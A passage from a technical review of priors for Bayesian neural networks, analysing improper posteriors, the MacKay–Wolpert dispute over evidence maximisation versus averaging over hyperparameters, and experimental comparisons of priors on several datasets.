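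The four data points show that this condition matters. Two hidden units can fit them exactly, with a gentle rise across the whole range and a sharp drop at $x = 2.5$. The sampler draws $\sigma^2$ from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape $\frac12$, so every step is valid. In the four-dimensional space of hidden-layer weights, the exact fits form a three-dimensional surface. Near this surface, $R^{-1/2}$ behaves like one over the distance to it, so the integral diverges even though both of Lee's bounds hold.

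A network with fewer weights than observations, such as Lee's abalone network, usually cannot fit noisy data exactly. The hybrid prior also requires that the network cannot fit the data exactly, since a Gaussian on the hidden-layer weights does not prevent it.

### When the bound becomes the prior

A finite integral is not enough if its value depends mostly on $D$. Lee considers his constants harmless because very steep units are numerically indistinguishable, but the volume of parameter space these units occupy still affects the posterior. Raising $D$ from 100,000 to a million multiplies their mass by $10^{p+1}$ per unit.

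A rough comparison shows when this matters. Suppose the posterior around a smooth fit is about 1 wide in each hidden-layer weight, and replacing one smooth unit by a step multiplies the residual sum of squares by $\rho$. The steps gain a factor of about $D^{p+1}$ in volume and lose a factor of $\rho^{(n-H-1)/2}$ in likelihood. The smooth fit has more posterior mass only if

$$\rho^{(n-H-1)/2} > D^{p+1}.$$

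The table gives the smallest increase in squared error that satisfies this condition when $D = 100{,}000$. The robot arm has two outputs, so its exponent is based on 400 data values and 14 output weights.

| Data | Inputs | $D^{p+1}$ | Data values minus output weights | Increase in error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, 1 unit | 1 | $10^{10}$ | 2 | $10^{10}$-fold |
| 50 points, 3 units | 1 | $10^{10}$ | 46 | 2.7-fold |
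| Robot arm, 6 units | 2 | $10^{15}$ | 386 | 20% |
| Abalone, 2 units | 7 | $10^{40}$ | 3,130 | 6% |

The robot arm data are safe because the true function is smooth and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a step would raise the error by far more than 20%. The abalone data are less clear. Lee's network explained about a third of the variance, so a step that lost a tenth of that explained variance would raise the error by only about 5%. This comparison ignores how precisely a step has to be placed, which counts against the steps, but it shows that $D$ can matter even with thousands of observations.

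With enough data the likelihood dominates, because its factor grows exponentially with the sample size $n$. This agrees with Lee's consistency theorem, which lets $D$ grow with $n$, but more slowly than $\exp(n^r)$ for every positive $r$. A very wide proper prior has the same weakness as the bound. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100,000 guarantees a finite integral over the hidden-layer weights but still puts nearly all its mass on steps.

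Lee would not have seen any of this in his sampler's output. On the robot arm data he ran 40,000 iterations with a step size of 0.05. A random walk would move each weight about $0.05\sqrt{40{,}000} = 10$ units in that time, and would need around $4 \times 10^{12}$ iterations to reach 100,000. The chain therefore stays near its starting point, which acts as an unstated prior against steep units. Lee's good predictions support this combination of prior, starting point and run length much more strongly than they support the flat prior alone.

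### Jeffreys priors

Lee concludes that both Jeffreys priors also give improper posteriors, because their determinants are positive over an infinite region of the hidden-layer weights. This does not follow, since a positive function can have a finite integral over such a region. In the independence Jeffreys prior, the factor $|F'F|^{1/2}$ falls exponentially as a unit gets steeper, once its transition is narrower than the spacing of the data points.

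Its total mass over the hidden-layer weights is finite. For a single unit, the factor measures the area of the surface that the unit's outputs trace out as its weights vary. Because all the outputs lie between 0 and 1, this area is at most the number of ways to choose $p+1$ of the $n$ observations, which is 6 for the four-point data. For several units, the total mass is at most the product of the limits for each unit.

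So the infinite tail of the flat prior is not a problem here. With one input, the nearly flat unit still makes the posterior improper, because the factor does not vanish at $\gamma_1 = 0$. With more inputs, Lee's argument does not settle whether the posterior is improper, and his argument about the joint Jeffreys prior has the same gap.

### Flat priors one level up

An improper hyperprior can spoil the posterior in the opposite way, by putting infinite mass on weights of zero. Give the weights the usual Gaussian prior with precision $\alpha$, and let $\log\alpha$ have a flat prior, the standard choice for an unknown scale. As MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, shows, averaging over $\alpha$ gives

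$$p(w) \propto \int_0^\infty \alpha^{K/2}\, e^{-\alpha\sum w_k^2/2}\;\frac{d\alpha}{\alpha} \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_k w_k^2\Big)^{-K/2}.$$

At distance $r$ from the origin this density is $r^{-K}$, and a thin shell there has volume proportional to $r^{K-1}dr$. The shell's mass is therefore proportional to $dr/r$, which has an infinite integral near zero. The likelihood is positive when all the weights are zero, so the posterior also has infinite mass near the origin.

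The example with one observation shows how an invalid posterior is connected to a perfect fit. If $\mu \sim N(0, 1/\alpha)$, then $y$ has variance $\sigma^2 + 1/\alpha$. The observation is consistent with all the variation being signal ($\sigma^2 = 0$), so a log-flat prior on $\sigma^2$ gives no valid posterior. It is also consistent with all the variation being noise ($1/\alpha = 0$), so a log-flat prior on $\alpha$ fails too.

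To fix this, MacKay cuts off the range of $\alpha$ at both ends. He expects the far tail to contain negligible mass in many problems, but its mass is not negligible in the four-point example. The evidence for $\alpha$ peaks at $\alpha = 0.3$, then levels off at almost a quarter of its peak value as $\alpha$ grows. With an upper cut-off of $10^{10}$, nearly half the posterior probability lies above $\alpha = 100$, where the fit is practically a flat line. With a cut-off of $10^{20}$, that share rises to about two thirds. More informative data would lower the plateau, but never to zero.

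A hyperprior uniform in $\alpha$ itself is worse, since it has even more mass at large $\alpha$. Wolpert notes in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* that the most probable weights under this hyperprior are all exactly zero, whatever the data. He attributes this to the hyperprior's infinite integral, and adds that cutting it off at a large $\alpha$ still leaves the most probable weights very close to zero.

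If every weight has its own precision, each one can cause the failure. Dixit and Roy show this for the relevance vector machine with a prior proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}$ on each precision $\lambda$. Averaging over $\lambda$ is possible only if $a > -\frac12$, and gives the weight a density proportional to $|w|^{-(2a+1)}$. This density has finite mass near zero only if $a < 0$. Dixit and Roy prove that the posterior is proper only if $a$ lies between these limits. Michael Tipping, who introduced the model in 2001, used a uniform prior ($a = 1$) in one version and a log-uniform prior ($a = 0$) in another, so neither version has a proper posterior.

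Tipping's predictions are valid as empirical Bayes, because he fixed the precisions at the values that maximise the marginal likelihood. Dixit and Roy object only to presenting them as approximating a hierarchical posterior that does not exist. They show that a half-Cauchy prior on each weight's standard deviation gives a proper posterior, even with certain improper priors on the noise.

### The log-uniform prior in dropout

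The case $a = 0$ also appears in modern deep learning. Dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting, multiplies a layer's inputs by random noise during training. One version, variational Gaussian dropout, interprets this as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior. For the noise to be the only form of regularisation, the prior must not shrink the weights, and only the log-uniform prior $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$ meets this requirement.

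In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove that the exact posterior under this prior is improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w = 0$ for some weight. Standard networks meet this condition. The rescaling-invariant prior $1/(w\,w')$ for ReLU networks has the same problem. The prior's tails can also make the posterior improper. For example, in a logistic regression with a single observation of class 1 at $x = 1$, the posterior has infinite mass both near zero and at large positive weights.

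*Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) identifies the infinite integral as a flaw in the whole model and fixes it by limiting the prior to a finite range of $\log|w|$. Hron and colleagues tested this on the same logistic regression. If $|w|$ is limited to between $e^{-b}$ and $e^{b}$, the posterior mean of $w$ is about $e^b/2b$, which is 15 for $b = 5$ and 1,100 for $b = 10$. Widening the two ends at different rates can instead make the mean tend to zero or to any positive number. The limits are therefore a substantive prior assumption and need a justification.

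Dropout still works well in practice. Hron and colleagues explain this by showing that the objective users optimise is finite up to a constant and behaves like a penalised likelihood. However, dropout's uncertainty estimates lack the usual Bayesian meaning. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) replaces the log-uniform prior with a proper hierarchical one.

### Why the sampler gives no warning

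In *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling*, Hobert and Casella ran a Gibbs sampler on a model that they knew had no valid posterior. The data were seven groups of five simulated measurements, with a log-flat prior on the variance between groups. This variance corresponds to $1/\alpha$, and the posterior has infinite mass at zero variance. After 15,000 iterations they saw no sign of trouble, and histograms of the next 1,000 draws looked reasonable.

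They then started the variance at $10^{-50}$. It was around $10^{-122}$ after 20,000 iterations but had returned to ordinary values by the end of a million. A chain like this alternates between long periods in a sensible region and equally long periods far outside it. In the long run, the probability of finding it in any bounded region falls to zero. *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models* (2011) explains that, for the models it covers, the chain has a stable long-run distribution if and only if the posterior is proper. Standard convergence tests do not help, because they assume that the chain will converge and are used only to judge when it has.

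Some statisticians think an improper posterior can be meaningful. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) treats it as a legitimate record of what the data have added, which can then be updated with more data. For a coin with the prior $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability of heads, the posterior is improper until the data include both a head and a tail.

This defence works for some of the failures in a network, because more data can make the classes overlap or make a perfect fit impossible. But no finite amount of data removes the infinite tail of steep units or the infinite mass at zero weights, so a user who needs predictions has to change the prior.

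### Checking a prior before using it

Users often don't check that the posterior is proper. *How proper are Bayesian models in the astronomical literature?* (2017) examined 75 articles with Bayesian analyses and found that 23 had not established this. It recommends either proving that the posterior is proper or using jointly proper priors. *Bayesian Graphical Models under Positivity Constraints* (2026) proves that its posterior is proper before sampling from it. For a neural network, the following checks cover the failures above.

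1. Integrate out the output weights and noise variance, if they have standard distributions, and examine what remains as each hidden-layer weight goes to infinity and as each slope goes to zero. Proper conditional distributions are not enough.
2. Train the network without a penalty. If it fits a regression dataset exactly, give $\sigma^2$ a proper prior or a lower limit based on the precision of the measurements. If it classifies every training case correctly, do not use a flat prior on the output weights.
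3. Use proper priors for the scales of the weights. Hobert and Casella suggest inverse-gamma priors with very small parameters, but Gelman's warning applies to these, so a half-Cauchy on the standard deviation is safer.
4. Multiply every bound or cut-off by ten and repeat the analysis. A short chain may never get near the bound, so estimate the change in volume by hand as well.
5. Start some chains in the suspect regions, with very steep units, a tiny noise variance or a huge $\alpha$. A chain that stays there is a warning, but one that returns proves nothing.

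## Whether to optimise hyperparameters or average over them

A proper hyperprior makes the posterior valid, but the user still has to decide whether to optimise $\alpha$ or average over it. MacKay's evidence method fixes $\alpha$ at one value, which he defended as an approximation to the hierarchical approach of averaging over all values. In 1993 Wolpert objected that neural networks don't require this approximation, because the integral over $\alpha$ has a closed form. Much of the argument that followed was about what to do after integrating.

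### Wolpert's objections

Buntine and Weigend had already integrated the hyperparameters out in 1991. Wolpert did the same with the hyperpriors that he attributes to MacKay, uniform in $\alpha$ and in the noise precision $1/\sigma^2$. Averaging the Gaussian prior over $\alpha$ leaves a power of the sum of squared weights, and averaging the likelihood over the noise leaves a power of the squared error $S(w)$:

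$$p(w \mid D) \propto S(w)^{-(n/2+1)}\,\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K w_k^2\Big)^{-(K/2+1)}.$$

This formula holds for every dataset, whereas the evidence method must re-estimate $\alpha$ for each one. Wolpert therefore thought maximising the evidence added work and error for no benefit. With a known noise level, the exact mode is the all-zero one described earlier. He called this answer silly, but because it is exact, he described the evidence method's answer as "in toto approximation error".

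Wolpert also rejected MacKay's claim that the evidence lets a user evaluate priors in the light of the data. Once the hyperprior is chosen, the prior on the weights is $\int p(w \mid \alpha)\,p(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, and no data can change it. The evidence method replaces this prior with a single Gaussian, and Wolpert proved that the two are equal only if the hyperprior puts all its mass on one value of $\alpha$. He is right that the user still makes a subjective choice. But the method only requires a measure of which values of $\alpha$ the data favour within the chosen hierarchy, which the evidence provides.

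MacKay's experiments did not impress Wolpert either. In the curve-fitting example, the test error was practically the same for any $\alpha$ within three orders of magnitude around the chosen 2.5, so almost any method of setting $\alpha$ would have done about as well. In the robot arm problem, MacKay changed the prior after seeing that the evidence and the test error disagreed, so the test data were no longer independent. Wolpert asked why someone willing to look at held-out data would not set $\alpha$ by cross-validation. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but the argument from units of measurement supports a separate $\alpha$ for each group of weights without any test data.

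### Three ways to get predictions

Wolpert's formula gives the height of a density over $K$ weights, up to a constant. It does not give a prediction or an error bar, and MacKay complained in his 1996 reply that not every author explained how to get one. There are three procedures to distinguish:

- The evidence method integrates over the weights, maximises over $\alpha$, and then makes predictions with $\alpha$ fixed at the maximum.
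- The peak method integrates over $\alpha$, maximises over the weights, and fits a Gaussian around that peak. MacKay calls it the MAP method and bases his version on Buntine and Weigend's suggestions.
- Full averaging integrates over both, usually by MCMC.

MacKay's reply compares the evidence method with the peak method. He treats full averaging as the ideal that both are trying to approximate.

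### The widget example

Suppose we measure an unknown property $w_i$ of each of four widgets, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior is $w_i \sim N(0, 1/\alpha)$, and the hyperprior is flat in the logarithm of the prior standard deviation, which ranges from 0.1 to 10. The measurements are 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, and their squares sum to 36.16.

For a fixed $\alpha$, the estimate for each widget is its measurement divided by $1+\alpha$. Each measured widget has $\lambda = 1$, so $g = 4/(1+\alpha)$. The evidence update $\alpha = g/\sum \hat w_i^2$ becomes

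$$\alpha = \frac{4/(1+\alpha)}{36.16/(1+\alpha)^2} = \frac{4(1+\alpha)}{36.16}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{4}{32.16} = 0.124.$$

For the peak method, integrating over $\alpha$ gives a prior density proportional to $(\sum w_i^2)^{-K/2}$, if one ignores the limits at 0.1 and 10. Differentiating its logarithm shows that it pulls on the weights exactly as weight decay with $\alpha = K/\sum w_i^2$ would. With $K = 4$,

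$$\alpha = \frac{4(1+\alpha)^2}{36.16}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = 0.145.$$

The equation's second solution, at 6.9, is a local minimum between this peak and the origin. The two methods give nearly the same result.

Now suppose a box next door holds four more widgets that nobody has measured. They provide no information, so the estimates for the first four should stay the same. The evidence method leaves those estimates unchanged, because an unmeasured widget has $\lambda = 0$ and adds nothing to $g$, and its estimate of zero adds nothing to the sum of squares. But the peak method now has $K = 8$, and its highest peak moves to $\alpha = 79.2$. The table includes full averaging under the same hyperprior for comparison.

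| Method | Widgets | $\alpha$ | Estimates for the measured widgets | Error bar, measured | Error bar, unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 4 | 0.124 | 2.8, −2.8, 2.5, −2.5 | 0.9 | – |
| Peak | 4 | 0.145 | 2.8, −2.8, 2.4, −2.4 | 0.9 | – |
| Full averaging | 4 | averaged | 2.8, −2.8, 2.5, −2.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Evidence | 8 | 0.124 | 2.8, −2.8, 2.5, −2.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Peak | 8 | 79.2 | 0.040, −0.040, 0.035, −0.035 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
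| Full averaging | 8 | averaged | 2.8, −2.8, 2.5, −2.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

With eight widgets, the peak method estimates $0.04 \pm 0.11$ for a widget that measured 3.2, which is badly wrong and has a very small error bar. MacKay points out that the same thing happens in a network with many poorly determined weights. Pruning weights that are already zero should not change the best weight decay for the rest, but under the peak method it does.

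### Dividing by K instead of g

Both methods estimate the prior variance $1/\alpha$ from a sum of squared weights. The evidence method divides the sum by $g$, here 3.6, while the peak method divides it by $K = 8$, as if the four zeros were real observations of small weights. MacKay compares this to the two standard deviation buttons on a calculator, which divide by $N$ and $N-1$. Those two divisors usually give similar results, but in a network $K$ can be a hundred times $g$.

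Dividing by $K$ also creates a feedback loop, because a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the estimates, which lowers the sum of squares and raises $\alpha$ again. With eight widgets, $\alpha$ can still settle at 0.49, where the estimates are about 2.1 and 1.9, but the posterior density at the peak near zero is about 2,000 times higher. With ten or more widgets, the moderate solution disappears. The value 79.2 comes largely from the hyperprior, whose lower limit of 0.1 on the standard deviation keeps $\alpha$ below 100. If the limit were 0.01, the highest peak would be near zero even with only the four measured widgets.

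The peak near zero is so high because a narrow Gaussian in many dimensions has an enormous density at its centre. MacKay compares two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions whose standard deviations differ by 1%. The narrower one is about 20,000 times as dense at the centre, although both have the same total mass and nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from the centre. Averaging over $\alpha$ mixes many such Gaussians, and the narrowest dominate the density near zero.

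Predictions depend on probability mass, and very little of it lies near zero. In the widget example, the posterior probability that $\alpha$ exceeds 10 is about 1 in 50,000, with or without the unmeasured widgets. A converged sampler would hardly ever visit the region where the peak method puts its estimate. MacKay's example is therefore a strong argument against maximising over the weights after integrating out $\alpha$, but not against full averaging, which gives the correct answer for the widgets.

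Integrating out a hyperparameter exactly is not a problem in itself. Neal's 1992 Monte Carlo method did this for the noise level and then sampled the weights. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) likewise integrates out the variance of a network's weights to get a Student-t prior. Problems arise when someone summarises the resulting density by its highest point. A sampler could also target Wolpert's formula if the hyperprior were changed to make the posterior proper.

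Integrating out the noise variance biases the peak in the other direction, towards fitting the data too closely, because it amounts to estimating $\sigma^2$ by $S/n$ instead of $S/(n-g)$. MacKay notes that the two biases cancel when $g/K = n/(n+K)$. With as many weights as observations, they cancel only if the data determine exactly half the weights, so the cancellation is unreliable.

### How close the evidence method comes

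Wolpert complained that users of the evidence method never checked when it was valid, and gave three conditions that together are sufficient:

1. The posterior for $\alpha$ has a sharp peak.
2. The posterior for the weights given $\alpha$ changes little across that peak.
3. Values of $\alpha$ outside the peak contribute almost nothing to the posterior density of any weight vector.

The test he derived from the third condition requires $K/\sum w_k^2$ to lie within the peak for $\alpha$ for every weight vector with a non-negligible posterior density. The most probable weights under the evidence method often fail it. For example, if the data determine 100 directions in a network with 10,000 weights, $K/\sum \hat w_k^2$ is 100 times as large as the estimated $\alpha$, while the peak is only about 14% wide.

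However, the most probable weights are not typical of the posterior. MacKay shows that the average sum of squares over draws from the evidence method's own Gaussian is exactly $K/\alpha$, so typical draws pass Wolpert's test. In the example with eight widgets, the sum of squares is 28.6 at the mode but averages 64.3 over draws, which gives $\alpha = 8/64.3 = 0.124$. Wolpert is right that the evidence method gets the density wrong, and MacKay says so too, but for predictions it matters more that the mass is in roughly the right place.

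For linear models, MacKay worked out the remaining error. When $g$ is large and $\alpha$ has a single sharp peak, fixing $\alpha$ has a negligible effect on the mean and variance of nearly every prediction. The exception is a prediction that depends on the weights in the direction of $\hat w$ itself, since that is the direction in which the estimates move as $\alpha$ changes. There the variance is too small. To correct this, MacKay adds a term to the variance of a prediction $y$:

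$$\frac{2}{g}\left(\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \log\alpha}\right)^2,$$

where $2/g$ is the squared error bar on $\log\alpha$ and $\hat y$ is the prediction at the most probable weights. For the widget that measured 3.2, the correction raises the error bar from 0.94 to 0.97. Full averaging gives 0.98.

MacKay thinks $g \approx 3$ is often enough, because $\log\alpha$ then has an error of about 0.8 and predictions seldom change much when $\alpha$ changes by a factor of two or three. In the widget example, $g = 3.6$, and his claim holds for the four measured widgets. For the unmeasured ones, the evidence method gives an error bar of 2.8, a quarter below the 3.7 from full averaging. The correction does not help there, because their estimate is zero for any $\alpha$. This difference in error bars matters for a network, which has many undetermined directions and may have to predict at inputs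 where those directions affect the output.

Wolpert and Strauss (1995), in *What Bayes Has to Say About the Evidence Procedure*, derived lower bounds on the gap between the evidence method and the hierarchical answer, and found that these bounds are often large for many quantities. MacKay did not change his conclusion, and in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999) he still describes the predictive error as negligible "under straightforward conditions". These positions are compatible, because the evidence method can be accurate when $g$ is large and poor when it is small.

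### Variances that go to zero

The evidence need not have a maximum at any finite $\alpha$. In the earlier example of four measurements of a Gaussian mean, the maximum was at $\sigma^2/n + 1/\alpha = \bar y^2$, with $\sigma^2/n = 0.25$. If the sample mean is 0.4, no positive prior variance satisfies this equation, and the evidence keeps rising as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Empirical Bayes then gives $\mu = 0$ with no uncertainty, whereas averaging over the two-value hyperprior from that example gives $0.33 \pm 0.45$. When the true mean is zero, the estimated prior variance is zero 68% of the time.

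Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024) show in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* that, as data accumulate, the estimated hyperparameter approaches the value that gives the true parameters the highest prior density. In a linear regression where each coefficient $\beta_j$ has its own prior variance, as in one form of automatic relevance determination, this value is $\beta_j^2$. If a coefficient is truly zero, its estimated variance therefore approaches zero and the prior becomes a spike. The empirical Bayes posterior then does not, in general, converge to the posterior from any ordinary prior, so it no longer approximates hierarchical Bayes.

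In the regular case, where the prior density at the true parameters stays bounded, empirical Bayes does much better. Rizzelli and colleagues prove that its posterior approaches the one from the best prior in the family, and does so faster than it approaches the usual large-sample Gaussian. A scale shared by many weights is regular unless all of them are zero. The scale for a single input is more likely to be irregular, because the weights leaving a useless input may all be zero, and automatic relevance determination is meant to find useless inputs.

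These theorems require a unique true parameter vector, apart from a separate result for mixture models. A network with interchangeable hidden units has no such vector, so the theorems are only a guide. More general theory is also only a guide. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo, 2012) gives conditions under which the two posteriors merge. *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood* (Rousseau and Szabo, 2015) proves that both converge to the truth at the same rate. Two posteriors with the same rate can still have quite different widths at any given sample size.

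The more hyperparameters there are, the riskier it is to optimise them. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) considers the limiting case, in which the prior can have any shape. The prior that maximises the evidence then puts all its mass on the weights with the highest likelihood, which are also the goal of unpenalised training. The Occam factor no longer protects against overfitting, because the prior has already shrunk to fit the posterior. MacKay's 28 constants were far from this limit, but giving each of 10,000 weights its own variance comes much closer.

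### Later comparisons

Full averaging has the clearest advantage when data are scarce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to reconstruct free energies from molecular simulations, and compares optimising its hyperparameters with sampling them by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The mean predictions were similar, but sampling consistently gave wider distributions, especially where there were few data and several hyperparameter settings remained plausible. The widget table shows the same pattern. Sampling added negligible computation compared with the simulations.

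Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, report that maximising the likelihood is brittle even for Gaussian processes, which engineers often wrongly presume to be very robust to overfitting. Their remedy is to choose the hyperparameters by other criteria rather than average over them. Marion and Saad (1996), in *Finite-size effects in Bayesian model selection and generalization*, had already found that with finite data, maximising the marginal likelihood does not minimise the error on new data, even in a linear problem that the model can learn.

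People mostly optimise hyperparameters because averaging over them takes longer. *Work While They Sleep* (2026) explains that in Bayesian optimisation, where a model is used to choose each experiment based on earlier results, full averaging requires a new MCMC run after every observation. It proposes doing this computation while waiting for results. For deep networks, Pal and Rai describe maximising the approximate evidence as a common alternative to using a validation set. Harvey and colleagues found that learning the hyperparameters from the training data was much faster than a grid search and about as accurate. But their method modifies the evidence bound, so their result does not show that maximising the evidence itself works well.

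These studies of sampling concern Gaussian processes, which have few hyperparameters and whose other unknowns can often be integrated out exactly. Integration is harder for a neural network. When $g$ is small, MacKay suggested keeping $\alpha$ as an explicit variable and integrating over it last. Lovick, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling*, automate a calculation of this kind. For each sampled value of the hyperparameters, their program finds the mode of the remaining parameters, applies the Laplace approximation there, and uses the resulting evidence to guide the sampler. The sampler only has to explore the hyperparameters, however many other parameters there are. But the method needs a posterior with one roughly Gaussian peak, and Lovick and colleagues give Bayesian neural networks as a case where the parameters and hyperparameters must be sampled jointly.

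It is also uncertain whether getting closer to the hierarchical posterior would improve a large network's predictions. Researchers have often found that these networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, which is the posterior density raised to a power greater than one, making it artificially narrow. Cheng and colleagues found that the strength of this effect depends heavily on how the posterior is approximated. They recommend choosing the approximation method and tuning the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on the family of prior. They did not compare ways of handling $\alpha$, but if the approximation to the posterior over the weights is crude, averaging over $\alpha$ may correct one of the smaller errors.

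A practical compromise is to average only where it is easy. In a regression network with a fixed hidden layer, the output weights can be integrated out exactly for any given weight scale and noise variance. For such models, Neal describes sampling just these two hyperparameters with MCMC and averaging the predictions, though the output weights can be sampled too. He calls maximising over the hyperparameters "semi-Bayesian" and notes that it is somewhat easier. For the scales of the hidden layer, optimising is reasonable when each scale governs many well-determined weights. Full sampling is worth the extra computing time when the dataset is small or each input has its own scale.

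## How the priors compare in overfitting

In theory, a flat prior should overfit once a network has many weights relative to the amount of data, and a prior with a suitable scale should not. Few published experiments isolate the effect of the prior, because most researchers changed the prior, the network size and the sampler together.

### Lee's five datasets

Lee compared his flat prior with Neal's hierarchical prior on five datasets. Three are regression problems: MacKay's robot arm, predicting the age of abalone from physical measurements, and predicting the median house price in Californian census blocks from eight variables. The other two are classification problems, predicting whether a Pima Indian woman has diabetes and whether a bank approved a loan application. The table gives the mean squared error on the test cases for the regression problems and the percentage of wrong answers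 for the classification problems.

| Data | Training cases | Test cases | Hidden units, flat | Error, flat | Hidden units, hierarchical | Error, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 200 | 200 | 6 | 0.00501 | not stated | 0.00549 |
| Abalone | 3,133 | 1,044 | 2 | 3.93 | 16 | 3.89 |
| House prices | 10,320 | 10,320 | 4 | 3.65 × 10⁹ | 20 | 6.10 × 10⁹ |
| Diabetes | 200 | 332 | 1 | 19.6% | 18 | 20.2% |
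| Loans | 4,000 | 4,508 | 2 | 31% | not stated | 29% |

The flat prior had the lower error on three of the five data sets, but most of the gaps are small. On the diabetes data, Lee's network misclassified 65 women and Neal's 67, and each count has a standard error of about 7. Ordinary logistic regression made 66 mistakes, which is unsurprising because Lee's network for this problem, with one hidden unit and four inputs, was little more than a logistic regression. An ordinary neural network made 75 mistakes, so both Bayesian networks may have avoided some overfitting, though this gap is also within the range of chance.

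The abalone errors differ by only 1%, much less than the computing times of twelve minutes and six hours.

On the robot arm data, noise alone contributes an expected error of 0.005. Lee's error was 0.00501, MacKay's was 0.00557, and Müller and Rios Insua's was 0.00620. The noise in 200 test cases varies by chance, so the 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.00035. Fitting the weights also adds error. In linear regression, estimating $K$ coefficients from $n$ observations raises the expected squared error on new data by a fraction of about $K/n$. Lee fitted 32 weights to 400 measured coordinates, so the same formula gives an expected error about 8% above 0.005, or 0.0054. His result was probably lower partly because the test set had slightly less noise than average. Andrieu, de Freitas and Doucet reached 0.00502 with a complex hierarchical prior on a related type of network, so a hierarchical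 prior does not rule out a good fit on these data.

The hierarchical prior did noticeably better only on the loan dataset. The difference of two percentage points amounts to about 90 applications, and each error rate has a standard error of 0.7 points. Many of the 23 inputs were correlated, and Lee's search for the best network kept only seven of them. Automatic relevance determination can instead keep a weak input and shrink its weights, which may explain the difference, though Lee did not test this.

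### Small networks leave little room to overfit

The networks in these comparisons differ in size as well as in prior, so a difference in error could come from either. A search chose one to six hidden units for the flat prior, whereas the hierarchical networks had 16 to 20 in the cases where Lee gives the number.

The small networks also had many training cases per weight. The abalone network had 19 weights and 165 cases per weight, so the $K/n$ rule predicts that overfitting would raise its error by only 0.6%. The loan network had about 210 cases per weight, the house-price network about 250 if it used all eight inputs, and the diabetes network 29. With so little overfitting, the choice of prior can hardly make a difference to it. Lee's results show that a flat prior works in a small, well-chosen network, which is how he recommends using it, but they don't show whether it works in a large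 one.

Lee could have separated the two effects by running both priors in both sizes of network. The abalone data would still have been an undemanding test, since a network with 16 hidden units and eight inputs has 161 weights, and the rule predicts a rise of only about 5% even without shrinkage. The diabetes data would have been more revealing, because a network with 18 hidden units and seven inputs has 163 weights for 200 training cases and could probably classify all of them correctly. The posterior would then be improper under an unbounded flat prior on the output weights.

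### The house-price gap

The house prices are the only dataset with a large difference between the networks. Lee's network had a typical error of about \$60,000 and explained 72% of the variance in the test prices, compared with \$78,000 and 54% for the hierarchical network. Lee notes only that the noninformative prior did significantly better.

The hierarchical network's error was 67% higher than the smaller network's, and overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The hierarchical network had 201 weights and 10,320 training cases, so even without a prior the $K/n$ rule predicts a rise in error of 2%. It must have fitted the data too loosely, because of either excessive shrinkage or a sampler that had not converged.

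The sampler is the more likely cause. On the abalone data, Neal's software took six hours to run 1,000 iterations. The house-price training set is more than three times as large and the network has more weights, so the same number of iterations would have taken about a day. Lee does not give the length of this run. He describes trying several settings of the prior for the abalone and diabetes data, but not for the house-price data.

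A linear regression on these prices would be a useful check, but Lee doesn't report one. A network with 20 hidden units can closely approximate any linear function, so a sampler that has converged under a reasonable prior should explain about as much variance as a linear fit, or more. If linear regression explains clearly more than 54%, the hierarchical result reflects a failed run or unsuitable constants and isn't evidence against hierarchical priors in general. Without that figure, this comparison is weak evidence about the priors, even though it has the largest gap in the table.

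### Five priors on the ozone data

The scale of a prior can matter as much as its type. In Lee's ozone example, Neal's prior gave a curve that followed many small features of the data, while the Müller–Rios Insua prior gave a smooth one. Weight decay on the hidden-layer weights gave the smoothest curve of the five priors, and the flat and independence Jeffreys priors gave curves with more features, as Neal's did.

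Neal's hierarchical prior therefore behaved much like a flat prior, while weight decay shrank the most. Lee chose the constants for both as examples, and other values could have made Neal's prior shrink more than weight decay.

Lee plotted the fitted curves but did not compute their error on new data. The extra features could be overfitting, or they could be real seasonal changes that the smoother curves missed. The example shows how much each prior can change the fit, but not which priors overfit more.

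### A network with more weights than observations

Lampinen and Vehtari tested hierarchical priors on a harder problem, predicting the percentage of air in concrete from 27 properties of its ingredients. Each measurement required preparing a mixture and casting test pieces, so they had only 215 samples. Their network had 10 hidden units and 291 weights. With more weights than samples, least squares could probably have fitted the data exactly.

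The experiments varied the prior and the noise model separately and kept the network size fixed. The baseline was a committee of ten networks, each trained until its error on its own held-out samples stopped falling. The table gives the root mean squared error from ten-fold cross-validation, as a fraction of the data's standard deviation.

| Method | Noise model | Relevance determination | Error |
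|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped committee | Gaussian | no | 0.30 |
| Bayesian network | Gaussian | no | 0.26 |
| Bayesian network | Student-t | no | 0.24 |
| Bayesian network | Gaussian | yes | 0.21 |
| Bayesian network | Student-t | yes | 0.19 |
| Gaussian process | Student-t | yes | 0.19 |

Giving each input its own variance cut the squared error by about a third under both noise models. The p-values were 0.04 and 0.07, from a test that tends to give slightly too many false positives. Since nothing else changed, this is much better evidence about a prior than any of Lee's comparisons. The Bayesian network without these extras was not significantly better than the committee, so averaging over the posterior did not give a significant improvement by itself.

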